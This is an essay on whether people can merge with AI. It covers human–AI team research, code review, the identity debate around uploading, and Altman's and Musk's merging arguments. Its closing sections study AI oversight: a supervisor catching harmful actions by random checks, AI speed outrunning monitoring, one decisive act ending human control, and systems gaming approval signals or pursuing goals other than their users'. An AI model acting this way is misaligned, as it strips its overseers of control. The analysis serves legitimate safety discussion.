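Chess is the familiar example of people and computers working as partners. After Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted games in which people played with a computer's help. These teams became known as centaurs. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament whose entrants included grandmasters with their own computers, apparently because the amateurs were better at managing their machines. The partnership that Licklider imagined lasted perhaps fifteen years in chess, because programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little in an ordinary game and can easily do harm by overruling the program.

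Chess might be unusual, but *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers many tasks. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In the combined results, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

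That average combines gains and losses, and the breakdown is the result most relevant to the bottleneck argument. Where people were better than the AI system, combining them gave a gain of 0.46 over people alone, but where the AI system was better, adding a person caused a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI system alone.

In one experiment, an AI system was right 73 per cent of the time both at classifying photographs of birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People classifying the birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI system. People judging the reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI system, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI system.

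The hotel result reflects a failure to choose well between the person's answer and the machine's, and people may still have had something to add. If their errors were independent, at least one of them would be right about 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.27 × 0.45), and a perfect chooser could have reached that score. As machines improve, though, the possible gain shrinks. With the same person and an AI system that is right 99 per cent of the time, a perfect chooser would reach 99.55 per cent. The person could then add at most about half a percentage point, and would have many more chances to spoil a correct answer.

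Margondai and colleagues note that most of the AI systems behind these results were simple classifiers that predate today's language models. This is a fair objection to using the results, but Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) largely answer it in *AutoAnalysis*. They used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The agents extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35.

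The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI system by itself. The researchers checked only thirty papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some errors may remain. They also included only peer-reviewed work, which tends to cover older models. But newer models would presumably perform better alone, and if the earlier pattern holds, the loss from adding a person should be larger.

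People might do better with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the first analysis and found that most experiments never told people whether their answers were right. Experiments that did tended to show better results from combining people and AI, though the evidence for this difference was tentative. Explanations from the AI system were associated with gains when people also got this feedback, and with losses when they didn't. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that the average loss is inevitable. It is a weaker reply to the bottleneck argument, because if the machine is better at every kind of case, feedback can at most teach people to leave the decisions to it.

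Dividing the work between people and AI is more promising. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's suggestion. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This is a correlation, but it makes sense because each can then do what it does best. Licklider gave the same reason for the partnership, but it holds only as long as people remain better than AI at something.

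### Code review as a test

He and colleagues studied the bottleneck at a company over 28 months, examining 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers. A pull request is a proposed change to the software, which a colleague normally reads before it joins the main code. AI made writing code much faster, but people could read it only about as fast as before.

By April 2026 the number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them was only 1.5 times as high, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The company closed the gap mainly by letting software do the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. People also looked less closely. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent,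 while about half of all pull requests still got human approval without comment.

This is close to what the bottleneck argument predicts. Pull requests written by AI took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to completion, and late in the period the company began to approve some changes automatically. As the queue grew, managers found ways around it without having to decide that human judgement was worthless.

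The benefits to the company are less certain than the changes it made. The number of pull requests per engineer roughly doubled, but after allowing for company-wide trends, He and colleagues estimated that AI had multiplied the number by about 1.46. The share of changes that engineers later had to reverse did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up. Such measures would miss problems that emerge slowly, such as code that nobody understands any more. The company was also unusually keen on AI, so other companies may change less.

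Some firms have chosen to go further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction from the software company StrongDM to its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Other developers insist that a person must stay accountable for every change and "own the merge button", the control that accepts new code. Accountability is a reason to keep people even if they are no better than the machine, although a tired reviewer who approves everything provides it only in name.

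Experimental evidence supports that worry. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent. In another study, recruiters with a better AI system read CVs less carefully and did worse than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one. So a person can stop contributing while still formally part of the system.

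None of these cases yet shows competition eliminating people. The company that He and colleagues studied had one and a half times as many reviewers at the end as at the start, and people still decided what software to build. The evidence supports the narrower claim that organisations start to take people out of a step when AI does it better or faster. The bottleneck argument needs this to extend to choosing goals, and whether it does is still open.

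### What competition might remove

Even if people merged with machines and remained competitive, they might lose what they cared about. In his 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution*, Nick Bostrom describes two ways that a rich and technologically advanced future could contain nothing of value.

In the first, uploads can buy modules for particular mental tasks. Suppose an upload who works as an architect replaces her arithmetic with a standard module because the module is faster. She then replaces her memory, her sense of space and finally her judgement of which design is best. Each swap makes her more competitive. If the modules are not conscious, the process could end with a highly productive system that experiences nothing.

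In the second, minds stay conscious but do nothing except work. People enjoy music, jokes, friendship and play partly because these things helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, for example by displaying health or winning allies. A mind that could prove its abilities with a certificate would not need to display them by dancing. If minds can copy themselves, those that spend all their time earning can afford more copies, and they will soon outnumber those that spend some of it on leisure.

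Bostrom argues that evolution favours whatever spreads, which in the past happened to include many things we value. He does not claim that either outcome is likely. He repeated the warning in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to the book, he also thought that minds which outsourced much of their thinking would become less distinct as individuals.

His remedy was for people to coordinate globally and change the rules so that minds with lives worth living could flourish. If an authority taxed copying, for instance, minds that did nothing but work would lose much of their advantage. The authority would have to cover nearly everyone, since those outside it could grow without limit.

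The argument is good as a warning, but it holds only if minds vary in how much leisure they want, pass this on to their copies and face competition fierce enough to punish small differences. People in rich countries have long spent a lot of money on things that don't help them reproduce. They could do so because there was a surplus, which cheap copying uses up in Bostrom's scenario.

The pressure in the third premise therefore continues after a person merges with AI. The competition that led them to accept the first device will also lead them to accept later ones, and one of these may eventually replace the part of them that wanted to merge.

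### Convergence or replacement

The fourth premise seems to do nearly the opposite of its intended job in the argument, which was to show that enhanced people will come to resemble machines. Suppose a law firm replaces one lawyer with software each year until no lawyers are left. Nobody would say that the lawyers and the software had become one kind, because the software replaced the lawyers.

An advocate can try to avoid this by claiming that the human part will remain important. But then the bottleneck argument applies, and slower hybrids would exist alongside faster machines with no human part. If the human part instead shrinks to nothing, there may well be only one category left, but it would not include humans.

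Moravec and Kurzweil would probably not be troubled by this. Moravec thought of the machines as our children, and parents do not usually object to being replaced by their children. Kurzweil wrote that all future machine intelligence will derive from human thinking, so its growth is the next step for a "human-technology civilization". But convergence in this sense is almost guaranteed, because everything people build derives from human thinking. Accounting software does too, yet we don't put it in the same category as accountants. Convergence of this kind would not be enough for someone who wants to live alongside superintelligence and not merely to have helped cause it.

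The better reply is that the law firm is the wrong comparison. The departing lawyers were distinct from the software that replaced them, but a woman who gradually replaces her brain with a computer over thirty years might remain the same person throughout. If she doesn't, the fourth premise describes the gradual death of everyone who tries this. If she does, it describes people turning into machines, and the argument shows that people and machines will become one kind, at least in the case of those who go through with the replacement.

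## Whether a person would survive a merger

If nobody survived having their brain replaced by a computer, replacement would leave one category only because people had died out. This would be hard to notice, since the machines might have our memories and believe they were us.

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) asks whether the resulting being would be conscious, meaning there would be something it is like to be it, and, separately, whether it would be the same person as before. The answers can differ, since your identical twin is conscious but isn't you.

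### Whether the result would be conscious

Chalmers imagines engineers replacing a woman's brain one small part at a time. Each silicon circuit responds to every input exactly as the old part did, so the rest of her brain receives the same signals as before. She behaves just as she would have without the surgery, and if she said that she was conscious before it, she still says so. In the end no brain tissue is left. Chalmers considers three things that could happen to her consciousness:

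1. It disappears suddenly, when the engineers replace one particular part.
2. It fades over many replacements.
3. It stays throughout.

Suppose the woman's consciousness disappears suddenly when the engineers replace one part. They could instead divide that part into ten pieces and replace them one at a time. Either her consciousness would fade over the ten steps, or it would disappear with one piece, which they could divide again. If they never found any fading, a single neuron or something even smaller would have to make the difference between full experience and none. Chalmers finds this extremely unlikely. Small causes can have sudden effects, as when a bridge collapses because one bolt fails, but in this case nothing else about the woman would change.

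If her experience faded instead, she might see the world in black and white halfway through, yet still pick out the ripe tomatoes and describe the colours of a sunset. She would presumably believe that her experience was as rich as ever. It would also be strange for her to be so wrong about her own experience while reasoning well about everything else. Chalmers concludes that her consciousness most plausibly stays throughout, and that a complete replacement would therefore be conscious too.

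This is a good argument if engineers can make perfect functional duplicates of the brain's parts. Chalmers states that assumption and accepts that such duplicates are impossible if neurons do something no computer can simulate. The argument covers only replacements that leave a person's thinking unchanged. People who want to keep up with AI want to think better, so their devices would have to do things the old tissue did not.

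### The biological reply

Some philosophers, most famously John Searle, hold that consciousness depends on biological processes. On this view, called biological naturalism, simulating a brain doesn't produce consciousness, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. Chalmers agrees about the storm, but points out that a simulated computer really is a computer. He offers the replacement argument as a reason to think consciousness is like computing rather than wetness.

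In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth challenges the assumption that silicon parts could duplicate neurons, giving examples of how closely a neuron's signalling depends on its being alive. Neurons signal with nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon part would have to detect it at an unworkable number of places. Some neurons also fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism. A silicon circuit has no metabolism, so it would have to simulate one to fire at the same moments.

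If the parts are not exact duplicates, the woman's behaviour may change, and a change in her experience would then be less surprising. Seth also reports the philosopher Ned Block's objection that the argument assumes its conclusion. If consciousness does depend on biology, her experience would change during the surgery, though she might not notice the change.

Seth accepts that these points don't prove that silicon can't be conscious. Consciousness may also not require exact duplication, since people stay conscious when they lose neurons or drink coffee. So Chalmers gives a fairly strong reason to expect a perfect duplicate to be conscious, but a much weaker reason to expect the same of any device engineers could actually build.

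The philosopher Susan Schneider hopes to settle the question by experiment. *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) describes her "chip test", in which surgeons replace brain tissue that supports consciousness with a chip and see whether the patient reports losing some experience. If patients kept reporting losses, that would be a useful warning. An absence of such reports would prove much less, because a chip that perfectly duplicated the tissue's function would lead the patient to report no loss whether or not they were still conscious.

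### Theories of what makes someone the same person

Even if the result would certainly be conscious, Chalmers thinks this would not settle who it was. Suppose he had a twin who matched him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kinds of conscious states, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. Having the same organisation is therefore not enough to be the same person. What else it takes depends on which theory of personal identity is right:

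- On *psychological* theories, you survive as whoever inherits your memories, beliefs and character in the right way.
- On *biological* theories, you survive only if a living organism or a brain does.
- On *soul* theories, you survive if an immaterial part of you does.
- On the *no-self* view, which Turner and Schneider associate with Hume and the Buddha, there are experiences but no underlying person to survive or die.

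Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 34 per cent leaned towards a psychological theory and 17 per cent towards a biological one. The respondents also considered a teleporter that destroys a traveller and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Thirty-eight per cent answered that the traveller survives, and 31 per cent that the traveller dies. Among those who favoured a psychological theory, 67 per cent chose survival, compared with 12 per cent of those who favoured a biological one.

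Kurzweil and Bostrom hold a version of the psychological theory that Schneider calls *patternism*. On this view, your essential feature is the way your brain processes information, and any system that processes information in the same way would be you. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The water changes every instant, but the pattern can last for years. Likewise, he persists even though the molecules in his brain keep changing.

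The comparison is not enough to support Kurzweil's view. In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Olson agrees that a living thing can replace all its matter over time, but denies that it can do so all at once. He argues that if people are material things, moving a person requires moving some matter, so you can no more send a person as information than you can send a shoe by telegraph.

Olson also doubts that a person could literally be a pattern. A pattern is like the text of *Moby-Dick*, which is the same in every copy and doesn't change or do anything, whereas people wake up, think and change their minds. A patternist could reply that a person is one particular instance of a pattern, like a single printed copy of the book. That seems more sensible, but burning one copy and printing another would destroy one instance and create a second.

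### The man who stayed in the scanner

In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?*, Schneider tests patternism with a case from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has a brain condition that could kill him at any moment. He pays a company to scan his brain and transfer him to an android body, and signs over his possessions and legal identity to the android. He lies in the scanner looking forward to his new life, but when the doctor tells him he can come out, he realises that he is still in his old body and still going to die. The android has all his memories up to the scan and believes the transfer worked.

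If having Jake's pattern were enough to be Jake, both the man and the android would be Jake. But they are in different places and have different futures, so Schneider concludes that the pattern isn't enough. She suggests also requiring that a person follow an unbroken path through space and time. Only the man who climbs out of the scanner meets this requirement. Destroying him during the scan wouldn't give the android a better claim to be Jake, so on this view uploading a person by scanning and copying would kill them. Some transhumanists agree. The New Atlantis reports that one, the philosopher Patrick Hopkins, argues that uploading will not preserve personal identity.

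Jake's case refutes the claim that the same pattern always makes the same person. Other psychological theorists can avoid this objection by adding a different condition, that you survive as your psychological successor only if you have just one. On that view, Jake would survive a scan that destroyed his body and made one android.

Olson shows that this condition has a consequence that is hard to accept. If a painless scan left your body unharmed but created a computer version of you, you would have two successors. Neither would be you, so a procedure no worse than an MRI would end your life. With a good enough scanner, this could happen in the middle of a sentence and nobody would notice. Adding a rule that the successor with the original body is you would avoid this, but then the body matters, and it becomes hard to explain why it doesn't matter in cases where the scan destroys it.

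### BioDave and DigiDave

Chalmers builds an explicit argument from cases like Jake's. In his example, someone scans Dave without harming him and runs a copy of him on a computer. Chalmers calls the man with the original body BioDave and the copy DigiDave.

1. After a harmless scan, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave after a harmless scan, he is not Dave after a destructive scan either.
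3. Therefore, after a destructive scan, DigiDave is not Dave.

One way to avoid the conclusion is to reject the second premise and say that Dave survives as whichever later being is most closely connected to him, which is BioDave if he exists and DigiDave otherwise. But suppose the computer is in Oslo and the scanner is in Sydney. Whether the person waking up in Oslo is Dave would then depend on whether a technician in Sydney had destroyed Dave's original body. Chalmers notes that many people will find it unacceptable for survival to depend on outside facts in this way.

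Rejecting the first premise means saying that DigiDave is Dave even when BioDave is still around. BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave, so both would be Dave, and therefore the same person. That is hard to believe if one is at the dentist and the other isn't.

A third response treats the scan as a case of *fission*, in which one person divides into two. In the standard example, surgeons move the two hemispheres of a patient's brain into different bodies, and both hemispheres continue to work well. Neither resulting person can simply be the patient, but it would be odd to say that the patient has suffered something as bad as death. Chalmers thinks this is the optimist's best reply.

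Chalmers also gives an argument that the person would survive. Suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with equivalent silicon each month for 100 months. Dave seems to be the same person after the first month as before it, the same after the second month as after the first, and so on. If every step preserves identity, the entirely artificial Dave at the end is still Dave. Anyone who denies this must say either that some single step kills him, even if each step replaces only one neuron, or that he survives to a smaller and smaller degree. Chalmers asks why the ordinary turnover of matter in the brain wouldn't then be slowly killing all of us.

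Chalmers adds that if Dave stays awake, his stream of consciousness can continue throughout, and it is hard to see how Dave could have died while it carried on. The surgeons could work faster, taking hours, then minutes, then seconds. If speed makes no difference, Dave survives even an instant replacement, which seems little different from a destructive scan. He says the best reply for someone who thinks copying is death is that the intermediate stages are essential.

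The comparison with ordinary turnover seems weaker than Chalmers suggests, because ordinary turnover replaces living tissue with living tissue. Someone who believes that we are essentially organisms can accept that we survive this and still deny that we would survive replacement by silicon. The argument is much stronger against people who already hold a psychological theory of personal identity. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement. He also leans towards optimism about destructive uploading, but would hesitate to try it.

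### Parfit's answer and slow enhancement

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is not identity but psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, keeping a belief or carrying out an intention. He called this relation R. The patient who divides in two has it to both of the resulting people, so he has what matters even though he is identical to neither. Parfit did not discuss uploading, but someone who accepts his view might regard a good copy as about as good as survival.

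Olson tests whether copying a person preserves what matters by imagining that kidnappers will scan his brain harmlessly, create a computer version of him and then torture whichever of the two he chooses. If copying does preserve what matters, a completely selfish Olson should be indifferent, but he would much rather they tortured the computer version. Most people would probably choose the same. Olson admits that he may be wrong about what is in his own interest, and our instincts about survival developed in a world where nobody could copy a person.

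Parfit's view is more helpful for slow changes, because relation R comes in degrees. Schneider, in *The Future of the Mind*, imagines someone who adds one chip and then another over many years, and asks when she would stop being herself. Suppose that from the age of 20 a woman changes 1 per cent of her memories, beliefs and traits every year, at random. The share of the original that remains after n years is:

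share remaining = 0.99ⁿ

If a woman stays 99 per cent the same from each year to the next, about 74 per cent of what she was at 20 is left after 30 years, and about half after 69 years. If enhancement lets her live to 320, about 5 per cent remains. The chain of connections never breaks, so a theory that requires only an unbroken chain implies that she survives completely, even though very little directly connects her at 320 to herself at 20. Parfit would say that we can know all this without a further fact about whether she "really" survived. On his view, it could be reasonable for her to care less about herself at 320 than about herself next year.

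Growing up changes people at least as much. A woman of 35 remembers almost nothing from before she was four and shares few of the beliefs she had at five. She has probably changed by more than the 26 per cent that 30 years of the imagined enhancement would bring. We don't think the child died, and we don't usually think she had a reason to avoid growing up.

Growing up and enhancement can both combine learning from experience with changes from outside. Schools, illnesses and medicines change children from outside, and an adult might have to practise for years to use a company's chip well. The two differ more in how well we can predict the result, since we know roughly how growing up turns out but nobody has met a posthuman. Growing up also slows down, while enhancement could continue for centuries. These differences could be good reasons for caution, but on a psychological theory they don't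 make slow enhancement a different kind of thing from growing up. For those who think that survival requires living tissue, it becomes different in kind once devices start to replace the brain.

The degree of change still creates a problem for transhumanists. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* argues that if they say a person is just a pattern, they must explain why anyone should want to survive as a posthuman in that sense, and if they keep the intuitive view of identity, they must explain how such survival is possible. The woman of 320 illustrates the first difficulty, because the 20-year-old could reasonably ask what she gains from the existence of someone who shares 5 per cent of her mind.

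### Looking for a safe route

Schneider's requirement of an unbroken path rules out copying, but its implications for gradual changes are less clear. A reviewer of her book *Artificial You* in The Philosophers' Magazine complains that the book gives no principled way to distinguish uploading, which would kill you, from small enhancements, which presumably would not.

In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber argues that people could survive gradual replacement but not copying, because only gradual replacement preserves enough *immanent causation*, in which a thing's earlier state causes its later state from within. If a garage changes a few parts of your car each year, it remains the same car, but if the garage scraps it and builds the same model from new parts, you have a new car.

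Weber illustrates the role of speed with an object that has 100 parts. He supposes that a new part counts as an old one after working in the object for three units of time. If r parts change per unit of time, the share of old parts once the process is under way is:

share of old parts = 1 − 3r/100

If an object has 100 parts and each replacement counts as new for three units of time, replacing one part per unit leaves old parts as 97 per cent of the object. These old parts almost entirely determine its next state. Their share falls to 85 per cent at five replacements per unit, 70 per cent at ten, and zero if all the parts are replaced at once. Similarly, a silicon neuron would become an established part of a brain after working in it for a while. Slow replacement would leave one brain whose material had gradually changed, whereas scanning and copying would create a second brain.

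Weber's answer offers a reason why speed might matter, which Chalmers found hard to see. It doesn't give a precise speed limit, and Weber accepts that there may be borderline cases, as there are with heaps of sand, though this is harder to accept about one's own life. His argument also assumes that you survive as long as the hardware of your mind continues to exist and work, even if it changes from tissue to silicon, and that silicon neurons can do the work of biological ones.

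Turner and Schneider advise against relying on those assumptions. If the mind depends on brain tissue, they argue, the person dies once enough of the tissue is gone, however gradual the loss. They recommend using AI to supplement an intact brain and biological treatments to keep that brain alive. They also want regulators to require sellers of enhancements to disclose the dispute about identity, as drug companies disclose medical risks.

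This advice is sensible for healthy people, who have a lot to lose, but less compelling for someone who is dying. Schneider told Horgan, in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, that if a tumour were going to kill her within a month, she might try some brain chips and hope for the best.

### What each theory permits

The table assumes that the result is conscious and that any changes to memory and character are gradual.

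| View | Coupling | Incorporation | Gradual replacement | Replacement by copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patternism | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives, and so does every extra copy |
| Psychological continuity, with only one successor | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives if there is exactly one successor |
| Continuing mental hardware (Weber) | Survives | Survives | Survives if it is slow enough | Dies |
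| Brain tissue is essential | Survives | Survives if enough tissue remains | Dies at some point | Dies |
| We are organisms (Olson) | Survives | Survives | Survives only as long as the living body does | Dies if the scan destroys the body; otherwise stays behind |
| No-self | No person to survive | No person to survive | No person to survive | No person to survive |

Coupling a person to a machine does not threaten the person's survival on any view that accepts that persons exist, but it does little to put people and AI systems in one category. Copying a person into a machine would do much more, but many philosophers think it would kill the person. Gradual replacement is therefore the best hope of surviving a complete change into a machine, though theories of personal identity disagree about whether it would preserve the person.

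Trying gradual replacement would not settle the disagreement, because the resulting being would probably say it had survived whether or not it had. Chalmers expects that most people will come to believe the procedure is safe once they have friends and relatives who have gone through it and seem normal. He is probably right, so the practice could spread widely even if it killed everyone who tried it.

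## Whether merging would reduce the risk from AI

Someone with these doubts about survival might still choose to merge if the alternative were permanently losing control to machines. Altman and Musk have both recommended merging for roughly this reason. Their arguments differ, but neither man explains why an AI system would come to share its human partner's goals.

### The case for merging

In *The Merge* (2017), Altman argued that superhuman AI will arrive unless people destroy themselves first, and that probably nobody can stop it. If two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will come into conflict. He therefore wanted people and AI to form "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

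1. AI systems more capable than people are coming, and nobody can stop them.
2. These systems will want to dominate, and so will people.
3. Two groups that want the same thing will fight if only one can have it.
4. Merging would put people and AI on one team, whose members care about each other.
5. Therefore merging is probably the best outcome available.

Altman gave no reason to expect members of the merged team to care about each other. People already belong to one species and have still often fought each other for dominance. He also counted very loose connections as merging, including becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". He thought the merge had already begun, because phones control what we do, social media feeds determine how we feel and search engines determine what we think. He disliked this, and wrote that he found the algorithms hard to resist and was angry and unhappy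 more often. If that is an early merge, it is a bad sign for further merging, because much of what worries people about AI is that machines will steer them where they don't want to go.

Musk's argument is about the speed of the connection. Tim Urban interviewed him for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017). Musk told him that people communicate with computers so slowly, often with two thumbs, that a fast AI system would simply carry on without them. The more separate the AI is from us, the more likely he thought it was to turn on us. His argument goes roughly as follows:

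1. A separate AI system that is vastly more intelligent than people may pursue goals that harm them.
2. A faster connection integrates an AI system more closely with a person.
3. With close enough integration, the AI system becomes part of the person.
4. A part of a person pursues what the person wants.
5. Therefore a fast enough connection would make AI pursue what people want.

Musk also made the political argument that if billions of people had AI extensions, they would decide the future collectively, and no single person could easily dominate the rest. But this argument holds only if each extension does what its owner wants, so it depends on the first argument.

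Urban doubted that even an interface with the whole brain would be enough, because computers would still think much faster than people. Musk promised little in reply. He said that a faster connection would not solve every problem but was "directionally correct", and that ending up as something like AI's house cat would be a good outcome.

### What Altman and Musk say now

Altman's position has changed a good deal. In August 2025 he said he would "definitely not" sew something to his brain, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech*. He wanted to think something and have ChatGPT respond, and suggested he might want a "read-only" device. Such a device would work much like a very good keyboard.

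By November 2026, Sam Altman was arguing in a post that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence, and that this requirement should ultimately constrain AI progress (The Tribune, *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*). On 30 November, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further and called for AI developers to agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with limits that could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They reasoned that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond our control if it were vastly beyond our understanding (Mint, *'People must remain in control of future'*).

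This undercuts Altman's 2017 argument, which recommended merging partly because he thought nobody could stop superhuman AI. If developers can agree on limits, people can avoid the conflict he feared without merging. He also now wants a better position than that of the house cat in Musk's comparison, saying "I don't want to be a Labrador," according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

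Enhancement still has an odd place in the new proposal, because it could permit developers to build stronger AI without bringing people any closer to it. Suppose AI may be at most three times as capable as the best human experts. If enhancement makes the experts 10 per cent more capable, developers may make AI 10 per cent more capable too, and the gap between them grows by 10 per cent. Altman and Brockman have not said where the first limit should be or who would enforce it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) adds that they would set thresholds using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests, though perplexity would be a strange way to measure whether people had become more capable.

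Musk seems to have changed his mind less. In June 2026 he claimed that Neuralink could one day give people "superhuman cybernetic abilities", according to The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026). He had told Urban in 2017 that people without disabilities would be able to use such a device in about eight to ten years, or between 2025 and 2027. At the end of 2026 Neuralink was still testing its implants on people with serious disabilities.

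### Three ways a brain interface might help

The philosopher Robert Long distinguishes three ways that BCIs might matter for AI safety in *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* (2021):

- *Enhancement* would make people more intelligent, including the researchers who work on alignment.
- *Merging* would join people to AI systems, as Altman and Musk proposed.
- An *alignment aid* would record data from people's brains and use it to train AI systems better.

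The alignment aid is the least familiar of these and needs the least new technology. Developers often train an AI system by showing a person two answers and asking which is better. Each choice gives at most one bit of information, so someone who makes one choice every 30 seconds provides at most 60 bits in half an hour. A recording of her brain might also show that she found the answer she chose funny but slightly dishonest.

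Long suggests several uses for such recordings, many of which came from conversations with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Developers could train a system to predict a person's brain activity as well as their words, in the hope that it would learn to think, and not only write, as people do. They could use signs of approval or discomfort in the brain as richer feedback. Or they could use the recordings to work out what people value, which is often unclear from behaviour alone. All of this requires only reading from the brain, and Long thinks existing non-surgical devices might be enough.

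Researchers would first have to find out which signals mean approval. Cheaper methods might also do nearly as well. A rating from 1 to 10 can provide up to 3.3 bits instead of one, and a camera can record facial expressions. Long admits that his proposals are sketchy. According to Foresight Institute's *Workshop Presentation Group 5*, a group that wanted to pursue such ideas at a 2023 workshop acknowledged that human data and testable hypotheses were scarce.

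niplav has a more basic objection, made in a comment on *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?*. The hard part of alignment is getting an AI system to pursue a chosen goal at all, and a better understanding of human values doesn't achieve that. A confidence trickster, for instance, may understand his victim's wishes perfectly. This seems right about the most dangerous cases, though better data could still help with systems that are trying to be useful and misjudge what people want. There is also a danger in measuring approval more precisely, because a system trained on the signal might become better at producing the feeling of approval without giving better answers.

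### Whether merging is more than faster interaction

niplav argues that a person at a keyboard can probably do anything to an AI system that a person with a BCI can do, only more slowly. On this view, if no way of interacting with an AI system makes it safe, interacting faster won't make it much safer.

A recent vision of merging fits this description. In July 2026, Naomi Bashkansky left OpenAI for Conduit, which wants to turn thoughts into text using a device worn on the head. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026), she predicts that AI will become "a natural, joyful extension of you". She imagines glancing at some charts for ten seconds one morning in 2027 while the device turns her vague reactions into instructions for an AI system. The longest of her sample instructions has 22 words. One instruction of that length every ten seconds would be 132 words a minute, slower than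 a spoken presentation. The device would save her the effort of putting her reactions into words, which could be very pleasant, but a separate AI system would still do the work.

Later she makes coffee and briefly thinks about the next day's lunch with a job candidate. The AI system infers that she might want an updated chart for the lunch and starts to prepare one without being asked. This is harmless here, but with more important decisions, it would be less clear who had made them.

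Speed matters most for supervision. niplav suggests that a person with a BCI might follow an AI system's reasoning as it happens and notice when it goes wrong. But a faster interface multiplies what a supervisor can check by a fixed factor, while AI keeps getting faster. Suppose an AI system takes 1,000 actions an hour and its supervisor can check 100 of them, or 10 per cent. An interface that doubles her speed raises this to 20 per cent. If the system then doubles its speed, her share falls back to 10 per cent, and after three more doublings it is 1.25 per cent.

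In general, the interface delays the decline by:

time gained = d × log₂(k)

Here d is the time AI takes to double its speed, and k is how many times faster the interface makes the supervisor. If AI doubles its speed every year, making the supervisor twice as fast gains one year, ten times as fast about 3.3 years, and a thousand times as fast about ten. So Musk is right that an increase of several orders of magnitude would be worth having, but only if the supervisor could use it. If Zheng and Meister are right that deliberate human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, k might be close to 1 for a healthy person who types well.

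Supervision is a little more effective than the argument implies, because a supervisor can check actions at random. If she checks 1.25 per cent of them, and the system does something harmful 100 times, she has a 72 per cent chance of catching it at least once. Doubling her speed raises this to 92 per cent. But if the system needs only one harmful action, doubling her speed raises her chance from 1.25 to only 2.5 per cent. Faster checking therefore helps much less against a single decisive act than against repeated misconduct, and one such act might be enough for people to lose control permanently. These figures also assume that she recognises a harmful action when she sees one, which becomes less likely as the system becomes harder to understand.

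### Whether joining an AI system to a person aligns it

Connecting an AI system to a person's brain does not change the system's goals. If the system already pursues what its user wants, she is safe using it at a keyboard, and an implant only adds convenience. If it pursues something else, the implant connects her brain to a system with goals other than hers. This objection, which niplav makes briefly, is probably the most damaging one, because it means that merging is safe only if somebody has already solved the problem it was meant to solve.

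Musk would presumably reply that the AI system becomes part of the person, and that a part shares the goals of the whole. His own comparison with the limbic system counts against this. Urban describes his limbic system as wanting to procrastinate while his cortex wants to work. A smoker's cravings are also part of him, and acting on them may kill him. So an AI system could meet Clark and Chalmers's standards, or any others, for being part of someone's mind and still work against what that person wants on reflection.

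Making an AI system's answers feel like the user's own thoughts, as Musk hopes, would not reduce the risk. People can doubt an adviser, ask for reasons or get a second opinion, but they are much less likely to do this with an idea that seems to be their own. Urban wrote that he could grasp the idea of being the AI only for short periods, and kept returning to the picture of a separate system he was communicating with. Users would be safer if they kept thinking of the AI as separate.

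Merging also doesn't settle which of a person's wishes the AI system should follow. A 2017 reply to Musk in The Conversation pointed out that a machine connected to a brain would have to filter out fleeting thoughts and unconscious biases. An angry driver may briefly want to ram the car in front but would be horrified if his car did it. Connecting an AI system to a brain leaves two alignment problems unsolved, because the system still needs a good model of which wishes the person would endorse, and it still has to act on that model.

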